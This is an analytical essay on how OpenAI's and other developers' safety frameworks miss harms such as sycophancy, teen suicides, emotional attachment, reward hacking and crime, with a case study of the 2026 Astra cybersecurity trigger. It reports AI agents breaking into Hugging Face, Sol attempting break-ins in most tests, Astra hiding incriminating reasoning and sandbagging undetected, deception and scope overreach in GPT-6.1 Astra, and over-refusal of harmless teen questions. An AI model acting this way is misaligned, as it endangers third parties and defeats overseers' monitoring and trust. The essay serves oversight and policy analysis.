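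After Reuters exposed Meta's rules on children in August 2025, the company said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or romance with teenagers. In October it announced controls that would let parents switch off private chats with AI characters, block particular characters and see the general topics of conversation. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to the characters while it prepared a new version with those controls, but left its general assistant available to them. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that in August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including those that involve AI chatbots.

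### The laws that followed

On 11 September 2025, about two weeks after the Raine family sued, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test the effects of companion chatbots on children, make money from engagement and enforce age limits. The consumer protection agency used its power to study an industry, so the companies had to provide information but did not have to change their products.

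Two states already had rules passed or close to passing.

| Law | In force from | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | 5 November 2025 | Have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services; tell users at the start, and every three hours in a continuing conversation, that they are not talking to a human | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
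| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a protocol on suicide and self-harm; disclose that the chatbot is AI if people could be misled; remind known minors every three hours to take a break; take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content for them | An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

Both laws apply to chatbots that can sustain a human-like relationship, which probably includes a general assistant with memory. They require a protocol but set no standard for how often it must work. A company whose assistant named a hotline in 23% of serious cases could argue that it had complied.

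California's duties towards minors apply only if the company knows that the user is a minor. If an assistant tells a user what to expect "at 13" on an account registered to an adult, a court may have to decide whether that counts as knowing. The three-hour rule requires reminders during continuing interactions, but a company that counted each chat separately, as ChatGPT's reminders appear to, might never count three hours.

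From July 2027, SB 243 will also require companies to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Those reports will provide some of the evidence on suicide that companies don't have to report under the state's law on catastrophic risk. The count will be hard to interpret because it will include referrals of people who didn't need them. In the Institute's tests, ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in answer to 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit disorder, though none of the questions called for one.

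Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025 and vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, the same day. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conduct, among other things. Newsom objected that it might amount to a complete ban for minors. Sixteen days later, Character.AI announced its own ban for minors. The Institute notes that a newer California law will require companies to switch off several data and advertising settings for teenagers. When the Institute tested ChatGPT accounts for 13-year-olds, personalised advertising was on by default, although testers saw no advertisements.

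Regulators elsewhere have relied more on age checks. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million in 2025, partly because the company had no effective way to keep minors out. Since March 2026, Australian industry codes have required AI companion services to keep children away from sexual content and material that encourages self-harm. China's July 2026 rules on human-like AI went furthest, because they protect adults as well as minors from being made dependent on it.

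OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* urges G7 governments to require companies to know when a user is a minor, through methods such as privacy-protecting age estimation. OpenAI already estimates users' ages, so such a rule would cost it less than it would cost a competitor without the data to do so.

### Privacy, autonomy and refusals

Age prediction requires a company to analyse everyone's behaviour to find a minority of users. It also tends to be more accurate with more personal signals, such as what people talk about and when they are awake. Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers* argues that companies overstate the conflict between safety and privacy, because many product choices serve both. An alert without a transcript is one example. A rule against training on teenagers' conversations would be another.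 The Institute found that OpenAI trains on these conversations unless the teenager or a parent opts out.

Age prediction can also benefit adults. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*, OpenAI had to identify minors before it could give adults some of the content it had restricted for everybody. For most adults whom the system mistakes for minors, the teen version is a nuisance that a selfie can fix. But someone with a long-standing AI partner would lose the relationship overnight, much as Replika's users did in 2023, and would have to submit a selfie to third-party software to recover it.

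Strict safeguards can also fail the people they protect. Ersoz and colleagues found that ChatGPT on a child's account often refused harmless questions about anatomy homework, historical texts that quoted slurs, and how to avoid being hacked. They recommend answering in a way that suits the user's age instead of refusing outright. Zhu and colleagues note that abrupt refusals can cause distress. This is also a reason to end access gradually, as Character.AI did by lowering its daily limit over four weeks, though that is a short time for a teenager who has talked to a character every day for a year.

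Parental alerts can also put teenagers in danger. One of the Institute's invented teenagers lived with an abusive father and told ChatGPT that he would hurt her if he found out. Each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time, and the trusted contact feature is for adults only, so OpenAI would have no safer person to notify for a real girl in that position. In another test, ChatGPT told the user of a 16-year-old's account that it would not contact parents, even though alerts were switched on. A teenager who believed this and whose parents were then alerted might not confide in anyone again. OpenAI could reduce both risks by letting teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, and by making ChatGPT describe its alerts accurately.

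## Why no trigger fired

None of these product safeguards resulted from a trigger, meaning a finding that a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can help explain why, because OpenAI publishes its criteria for tracking a hazard. A harm can set off the framework's commitments only if the framework covers the release and the hazard belongs to a tracked category. OpenAI adds a hazard to its tracked list only if it meets all five criteria. xAI and Meta never adopted these rules, so applying them to their chatbots is hypothetical.

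### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025, ten days after the date on version 2 of the framework. The framework covers an update only if it might plausibly reach a new capability threshold. OpenAI called this one a "mainline update", its name for routine improvements to ChatGPT's models. Nothing in OpenAI's accounts of the update suggests that it made GPT-4o better at biology or hacking, so the framework probably did not cover it.

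The clause on significant new features might have covered the update, which changed how ChatGPT used memory. But that clause applies only if a change makes OpenAI's existing reports on the model out of date. Those reports deal with tracked categories, and better use of memory would hardly change what GPT-4o could do in any of them.

The old persuasion category would probably not have stopped the April update, although the timing suggests that its removal mattered. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported on 16 April that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk, and nine days later its updated model was flattering hundreds of millions of people. But OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) restates the earlier rule against releasing any model that scored above medium, so GPT-4o's persuasion score must have been medium at most. The April update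 would hardly have raised that score, because it changed how often the model praised people, not how well it could argue.

OpenAI had foreseen part of the problem. Inquirer's *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o’s emotional impact* quotes the same system card on early testers whose language suggested they were forming connections with the model. The quote comes from a section on emotional reliance, which was not one of the four scored categories, so the warning could not affect the score that decided the release.

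Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts the update with two of OpenAI's public promises, the Model Spec's instruction not to be sycophantic and the framework's claim that the company builds for safety "at every step". The first comparison is fair, because the update made the model sycophantic. The second is weaker, because the framework's actual commitments concern severe harm in tracked categories.

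### The cases against the criteria

OpenAI has explained its reasoning only for persuasion, citing severity. For the other harms, the last column of the table gives an explanation based on the wording of the criteria.

| Harm | Would the framework cover the release? | Nearest hazard on OpenAI's lists | Criteria the harm fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Probably not, for an update like GPT-4o's | None since persuasion was dropped | Severe, unless small harms are added up; measurable; instantaneous or irremediable |
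| Self-harm and delusion | Yes for a new frontier model, but not for a routine update | None | Severe, unless separate deaths are added up; measurable; instantaneous or irremediable |
| Emotional attachment | Yes for a new frontier model, but not for a routine update | None | Severe; measurable; instantaneous or irremediable |
| Harmful prompts and content policies | No | None | Severe; measurable; net new, for hateful text |
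| Reward hacking | Yes for a new frontier model | AI self-improvement; undermining safeguards (research only) | Severe; measurable; usually instantaneous or irremediable |
| Ordinary crime | Yes for a new frontier model | Cybersecurity, for hacking; none for fraud or shootings | Severe; often net new |

Sycophancy and cheating both fail OpenAI's measurable criterion, even though researchers can measure them, because the criterion requires tests of a capability that closely tracks the potential for harm. GPT-5's cheating rate changed greatly with its instructions while its skill stayed about the same, so no test of skill would track the cheating rate.

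The net new criterion is easier to meet, because OpenAI compares the scale and cost of an outcome as well as its nature. People could make fake nude photographs in 2021, but probably not on the scale that Grok did. A scam that is profitable only because an assistant writes the messages might also meet the criterion.

Of these harms, crime comes closest to a tracked category. OpenAI's 2026 Frontier Governance Framework has three cyber tiers. The lowest covers models that may materially help an attack that uses known methods, and the framework gives campaigns that affect several organisations as an example. The extortion campaign run with Claude Code resembles that example. The second tier covers models that remove the obstacles to attacking at scale, and one criminal's campaign is not enough to prove that a model does this.

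### A diffuse harm, worked through

No harm in the table meets the severe criterion if OpenAI judges each victim separately. Some would meet it if OpenAI counted all the victims together, but no trigger would have fired even then. In a hypothetical case, a change to an assistant that causes one extra death a year per million users would kill 1,000 people a year if a billion people used it.

The standard in OpenAI's 2026 governance framework is a risk of more than 50 deaths "arising from a single incident". The 1,000 deaths would follow 1,000 different people's conversations, so no incident would have more than one victim. A regulator might instead treat the faulty change as the incident, but at fewer than three deaths a day, the change would have to stay in place for 19 days to pass 50. ChatGPT served the sycophantic version of GPT-4o to at least some users for about five days, which at this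 rate would mean 14 deaths. OpenAI's definition says that severe harm includes single incidents of this size, so other kinds of harm could also count, but it gives no threshold for scattered deaths.

The 2025 Preparedness Framework sets a much higher floor, the death or grave injury of thousands of people, but OpenAI does not say there that the harm must come from one incident. The 1,000 deaths a year fall just short of "thousands", though grave injuries also count. If 20 people seriously injured themselves for each one who died, which is another invented figure, the toll would be 21,000 a year. That would qualify as severe harm if harms from separate incidents can be added together.

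Two criteria would still exclude it:

- Measurable. If the extra deaths were suicides, they would be a rise of about 1%, which is very hard to detect. Developers can test how a model answers a suicidal user, but that shows how it tends to behave, not what it is able to do.
- Instantaneous or irremediable. Nobody can reverse a death, but the total that makes this harm severe builds up over months, and the developer can stop it from growing by withdrawing the change.

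It is less clear whether these harms meet the plausible and net new criteria. The lawsuits against OpenAI allege a causal path from conversation to death, which the company disputes. In 2021, people could already find encouragement to harm themselves online, but not from an AI companion that was always available to talk and had a billion users.

The exclusion can leave out a harm with the same expected death toll as one that the frameworks would track. Suppose a model creates a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a biological attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is also 1,000 deaths a year, but this risk would pass every criterion that the diffuse harm fails. One reason to treat them differently is that a developer can correct an assistant after the first few deaths, whereas nobody can recall a pathogen. But this assumes that the developer notices those deaths, and harm in private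 conversations has been among the slowest to come to light.

### Five reasons for omission

The table groups harms that OpenAI's rules miss for different reasons, and most of the harms have more than one.

Safety frameworks omitted sycophancy, most reward hacking and mass fraud because these do a small amount of harm to each of many people. A flattering answer or a function that works only for the tested cases rarely ruins anyone, and the total damage depends on how many people receive one.

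Reward hacking is the clearest case of a propensity that capability tests miss. Others are sycophancy and the weakening of safeguards in long conversations. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against a dangerous propensity only after a trigger, so a model below the thresholds can have such a propensity without the framework requiring safeguards against it.

Meta's rules on children, Grok's antisemitic posts and its sexualised images all resulted from the developer's own choices. When OpenAI plans safeguards, it considers two main routes to severe harm: a malicious user and a misaligned model acting on its own. Grok's July 2025 posts fit neither route well, because xAI's own instructions produced them. Refusals, user monitoring and access limits protect against users or the model, and a company that has chosen the wrong rule will probably train its model to refuse according to that rule.

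Attachment develops slowly, and the delusions grew over weeks of conversation. Ifländer and colleagues divide the emotional harms of AI into alienation from one's own feelings, unfair treatment and damage to relationships. They conclude that existing frameworks cover these harms narrowly or not at all, and that any adequate framework would have to address cumulative effects.

In the attachment and sycophancy cases, and in some of the medical ones, the person harmed is a willing user. Safeguards against misuse separate dangerous users from harmless ones, but a user who wants praise or companionship has no hostile purpose to detect. In the criminal cases, the user gets what they wanted and the person harmed is a stranger.

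Ordinary crime also falls outside the list, even though its harm can be immediate and easy to measure, because OpenAI counts only the harm that AI has added.

### What a count of missing risks proves

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks drawn from published research and sorted into 24 types. They found that the framework does not give 21 of the 24 types priority for evaluation.

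The framework asks for some research on three of the 21 types, such as AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The other 18 have neither a trigger nor a request for research. Most of the harms in the table above belong to three of those 18 types: overreliance and unsafe use; exposure to toxic content; and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Reward hacking is closest to the type about AI systems' own goals.

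This is useful confirmation because the catalogue was not built around recent scandals, but the number depends on how risks are classified and divided. Coggins and colleagues counted "governance failure" as partly evaluated because OpenAI tests for automated research that could move too fast for humans to oversee. They counted "competitive dynamics" as a subject of research because a clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. A stricter reader might reject both classifications, which would leave 20 types with no priority of any kind and 22 without evaluation. A catalogue that listed cyberattacks and biological weapons separately would also give different totals.

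Coggins and colleagues note that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for disallowed content, hallucinations, bias and deception, all outside the framework, so the count does not show that the company ignores the missing types. The gap they found is in what the framework requires OpenAI to do about the results.

A count also treats all types as equal. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate the same 24 types over several rounds, in which they could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The five types rated most severe included two that OpenAI partly evaluates: dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI's short list therefore covers some of the worst risks. But the experts gave 18 of the 24 types at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practices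 continued. They defined catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to institutions.

Those percentages are averages of opinion, as Saeri and colleagues stress, and experts could give the same rating while imagining very different events. They show that specialists do not regard the types missing from OpenAI's list as minor, but they are not a forecast that overreliance will kill a million people. Alexander Saeri worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent.

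Coggins and colleagues make a stronger claim in their title, that the framework guarantees nothing, because OpenAI's chief executive can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice or decide without it. That is a fair reading of the text, but OpenAI did act on the rules in August 2026, when it had to apply them to a model that might have been at the Critical level.

### The trigger that did fire

OpenAI had treated some models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, explains that staff had received strong test results for Astra over a few days and had concluded the night before that they could not rule out Critical capability, a more serious level than High. The company began stricter isolation and monitoring, and paused work that did not meet the new standard.

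The evidence about Astra was the kind the framework is built to find, and OpenAI could gather it in a laboratory before any customer had the model. According to OpenAI's account of 1 September, Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, staff built a second test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led work, it took control of a computer through a well-protected browser that had opened a single file.

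It is harder to say how much of the training pause the trigger caused. OpenAI attributed the two-week pause to both the Astra finding and the Hugging Face breach, and its September post describes the pause as following the breach. But *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The article also reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into four other services, and that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. A real incident can therefore lead a company to act without a threshold, much as the lawsuits did.

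Other effects, a delay and stronger protections, are easier to attribute to the trigger. After the 7 August finding, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, not only during training and evaluation. At first it limited advanced cybersecurity work with the model to a small group of testers. It kept the largest training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI formally classed Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

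OpenAI treated uncertainty in opposite ways in the two decisions. It acted on Astra because it could not rule out the danger. But it launched the GPT-4o update despite some testers' unease, because no rule counted such doubts as a reason to delay.

As part of its response to Astra, OpenAI also tested whether models would try to break into surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks they were given. Staff used the hardest tasks from the benchmark its agents had been working on when they attacked Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break in during 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra triggered the stricter rules even though it was less inclined to attack than Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High.

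Astra's perfect record calls for some caution because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When told to evade monitoring, Astra could also deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. Sol's 56% rate of attempted break-ins is easier to interpret, but version 2 of the framework has no threshold that this rate could cross.

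## Should the lists be longer?

OpenAI could add a threshold for how often a model misbehaves, restore persuasion as a tracked category, or add emotional reliance as a new one. The decision depends on how much a longer list would detract from the work on catastrophes, and on whether a new entry would have changed what happened in the cases.

### The defence of a short list

Each tracked category uses scarce people and computing power. OpenAI has to build capability tests, work out how severe harm could happen, design safeguards and present the results to senior staff. Even three categories have stretched the company. Cybersecurity was one of them when an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, yet Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring that model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Since OpenAI missed a danger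 in one of its three categories, it might do worse if it had to track 24.

More binding tests also mean more false alarms. Suppose each test independently has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a harmless model. With three tests, 14% of harmless releases would set off at least one alarm, and with 24 tests 71% would. Staff who saw an alarm at most launches would get used to explaining them away, and might explain away a real one about a pathogen. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes a similar problem that Anthropic saw in its earlier policy. Reaching a higher threshold would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one.

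A developer also has to prevent some harms, such as the release of an engineered virus, before they happen even once. For reversible harms, real use gives better information than laboratory tests, and delaying a useful product to look for all of them deprives people of its benefits.

Finally, a threshold binds a company only if its staff can tell when a model has reached it. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through OpenAI's terms of service, because the risk is hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than weapons or cyberattacks. Persuasion can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories, and an assistant needs the same skill to talk a user out of a delusion. On this view, OpenAI should handle such harms through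 its content rules, ordinary safety tests and monitoring rather than a catastrophe framework.

### How the defence fares against the cases

The claim that developers can correct lesser harms after release fits the GPT-4o update well, since OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. It fits the suicides poorly, because correcting the assistant cannot undo a death, and private conversations like Alice Carrier's were slow to come to light. When users have become attached to an assistant, the correction itself can hurt them.

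In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that if people can deal with a harm after it starts, that is a good reason to leave it off the list. But he argues that people may not be able to deal with persuasion this way, because those whom a model has persuaded may not want to stop it. He has in mind models far more persuasive than those of 2025, but a milder case occurred that August, when protests from GPT-4o's users led OpenAI to restore the model. Many of them had practical reasons for wanting it back, so the episode supports his point only in part.

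Whether a harm can be measured depends partly on effort, since OpenAI built a test for emotional reliance within months of the GPT-4o update. That test still wouldn't count under the framework, whose wording requires tests of capability.

Mowshowitz's broader complaint is that the framework covers only specific, named and measurable dangers. He calls it a doomed approach to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail". He also wants unknown dangers restored as a category, since a promise to revise the list once a danger becomes known protects nobody from its first appearance. The Hugging Face breach gives his argument some support. But the harms to users were mostly already known. Researchers had measured sycophancy in 2023, and OpenAI wrote about emotional reliance in GPT-4o's own system card in 2024, but it had no duty to act on either.

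Relying on other safety work has the same weakness. That work did not stop OpenAI from launching the GPT-4o update, which went against the company's own Model Spec, and most product safeguards came only after lawsuits or press reports. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics quoted by Goldman and Kahn, objected that downgrading persuasion ignores context, because persuasion may be "existentially dangerous to individuals such as children". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies dropping risks from their lists just as their systems come close to posing them.

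The argument from scarce attention is the hardest to dismiss, but it depends on the same people doing both jobs. The specialists who test whether a model could help a novice make a weapon are probably not the ones who grade its replies to lonely users, and OpenAI already pays for both. The two kinds of work do compete for senior staff's willingness to delay a launch. Repeating each failed test would reduce needless delays. If the errors in the second attempt were independent of those in the first, the share of harmless releases stopped by 24 tests would fall from 71% to 6%. Reaching a Critical threshold can also halt a model's development, while a poor score on flattery need only hold back one update until staff fix it.

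This favours a separate set of binding rules for behaviour over a longer list of catastrophes. Separate rules would also resolve part of the difficulty with the proposal from Ifländer and colleagues, who want safety work to recognise "affective safety", a class of risks that exist because people have emotions. They point out that content moderation and single-reply tests cover a harmful answer but miss harm that builds up over weeks. They cite an analysis of conversations with users who had come to harm, in which more than 70% of messages were sycophantic. Their diagnosis fits the cases well, but their definition would make a poor threshold. It includes any effect on a person's emotions that sets back their wellbeing, whether or not the person recognises it, and extends to software that misreads the emotions of certain social groups. A company could not tell when a model had crossed that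 threshold, but it could measure how often a model encouraged a simulated user to avoid her friends over 200 messages.

### New test areas

Google DeepMind has gone furthest in tracking manipulation, but its threshold covers only deliberate misuse that causes harm at severe scale. When an assistant reinforces one user's delusion, no one is deliberately misusing it, so the threshold would probably miss most of the cases here. The lower capability levels that Flynn and colleagues describe could help if the company applied them to manipulation. By contrast, OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium ratings in 2025, which Mowshowitz regretted because the ratings had let outsiders see how close each model was to danger.

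OpenAI's manipulation category constrains the company less than the other three categories in its Frontier Governance Framework, because OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm only for those three and prefers to monitor for manipulation. Monitoring works better for covert influence campaigns, which show up as patterns across many accounts, than for users' private dependence on an assistant, where the first evidence would be people who had already been harmed.

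In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 System Card Addendum* describes both as part of the safety review before deployment. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 System Card*, the test conversations are typically very long, and staff seed them with undesired behaviour from earlier models. The card also reports early measurements from live use. By September 2026 the company was testing mental health responses with simulated users who try to provoke bad answers, a step towards the longer tests that Ifländer and colleagues want.

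OpenAI has therefore promised to run these tests, but it did not name a score that would stop a release. Similarly, when the company advertised for a new head of preparedness in December 2025, Sam Altman named the effect of models on mental health among the challenges. The job covers the framework, but the framework's three tracked categories did not change.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave as reasons the model's high levels of deception and its willingness to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than its predecessor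 on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and one about reporting what it had done.

OpenAI's cancelled release of the successor to GPT-6 Astra is the clearest public case of a developer cancelling a release over a model's behaviour. Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it with extra safeguards. The successor failed on propensity, meaning how it tends to behave, for which OpenAI's framework has no threshold.

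However, the gate may not be wholly separate from the thresholds, because deception counts against the safety argument that OpenAI must make for a model rated High or Critical in cybersecurity. GPT-6.1 Astra was presumably about as capable as the model before it. A less capable assistant with the same habits might have been held to a lower standard. OpenAI has announced no comparable decision about flattery or emotional reliance.

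It is also unclear how bad such behavior must be for OpenAI to withhold a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reported that GPT-5.6 had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks, but the company released it. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse, or OpenAI may have become stricter after the Hugging Face breach. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the released GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it had invented identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret.

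Outsiders can't settle the question, because OpenAI publishes much more about the models it releases than about those it withholds. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a long chapter on alignment tests, with evaluations by the UK institute and Apollo Research. In October OpenAI published a card for a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra, but the recent updates on its *Deployment safety* page that autumn included none for GPT-6.1 Astra. Publishing the failed scores beside those of the released models would show what level of deception OpenAI considers too high.

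Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for cancelling the model but argues that no private company should decide whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI announced the cancellation a day before its annual developer event, and some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Rivals that are further behind have even more reason to launch. Jackson wants governments to assess models and make the decision instead. He also responds to the suspicion that OpenAI staged the cancellation for publicity by pointing to signs that investors have reacted badly to safety concerns.

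How much OpenAI gave up by its decision is a fair test of the gate's strength. OpenAI said that it would keep building on the same base model, and it published the system card for GPT-6.2 seven weeks later, on 17 November. Writing about OpenAI's training pause in August, Mowshowitz argued that such a step was "not the same as the system working", though he gave the company credit and thought that a company learns to make large sacrifices by making small ones. His argument also applies to this delay. GPT-6.2 Astra went on to cheat least of the 20 models in Gray Swan's comparison, which suggests that the delay was useful, but nobody knows whether OpenAI would have accepted a delay of a year.

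OpenAI has proposed applying the same discipline earlier, in a paper it published on the day of the cancellation. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company describes full safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration. Earlier checks would matter most for harms like the Hugging Face breach, which tests at release come too late to prevent.

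### What each remedy would close

| Remedy | Omission it would close | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| New tracked categories | Harms with no entry on the list | Habits, if the thresholds still measure ability; routine updates |
| A limit on total harm | Small harms to very many people | Harm that the developer can't detect or trace to its product |
| Behaviour tests before every update | Harmful habits, prompt changes and routine updates | Harm that takes months; policies that the company's leaders want |
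| Staged rollout with monitoring | Problems that appear only in real use | Harm slower than the rollout; harm that users enjoy |
| Outside audit | Developers judging their own results and choices | Whatever the auditor's standard leaves out |

A new category alone would have done little about the GPT-4o update, because the framework probably did not cover the release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had criticised the company days earlier for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models.

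A limit on total harm is hard to apply to deaths. If a billion people use an assistant, a limit of 50 additional suicides a year would mean detecting a rise of about 0.05%, which no study could do. Developers could instead limit something they can count, such as the number of suicidal users who get bad answers. At a hypothetical failure rate of 1%, ChatGPT would answer badly 12,000 of the 1.2 million users a week who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A limit of 6,000 would require the company to halve its failure rate, and to halve it again if the number of such users doubled. A pass mark for a test wouldn't require this, because it stays the same however many people use the product.

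Testing behaviour before every update would have covered the most cases. A test for flattery could have stopped the GPT-4o update, and a few ordinary questions would have exposed the edit that made Grok bring up South Africa. The rule would need an exception for urgent repairs, because a long review would have delayed the system prompt change that curbed GPT-4o's flattery. The company could make such a change at once and test it the next day.

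Staged rollout limits the damage from harms that tests miss. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week and staff need four weeks to notice. Releasing it to 900 million people at once would harm 36,000 of them, while starting with 1% would harm 360. But a staged rollout can still miss harms that take months to develop, as attachment can, or that staff don't measure. OpenAI tried the GPT-4o update on a small group first, and the group liked it, but that didn't show whether the update was safe.

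Unlike the other remedies, outside audits address the problem that the company sets and marks its own tests. Williams and Freund explain that under Anthropic's current policy, a third party checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures. An outsider reviews the substance of a risk report only if the model is "highly capable" (a very high bar) and Anthropic judges that it has significantly redacted the report. Anthropic says no well-established organisations exist to do more. Williams and Freund reply that committing to work with such organisations would encourage people to create them.

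An auditor who checked only whether Meta followed its own rules would have passed its chatbots in early 2025, because those rules permitted romantic conversations with children. To catch a bad rule, an outside body needs a say in setting the rules as well as access to the results.
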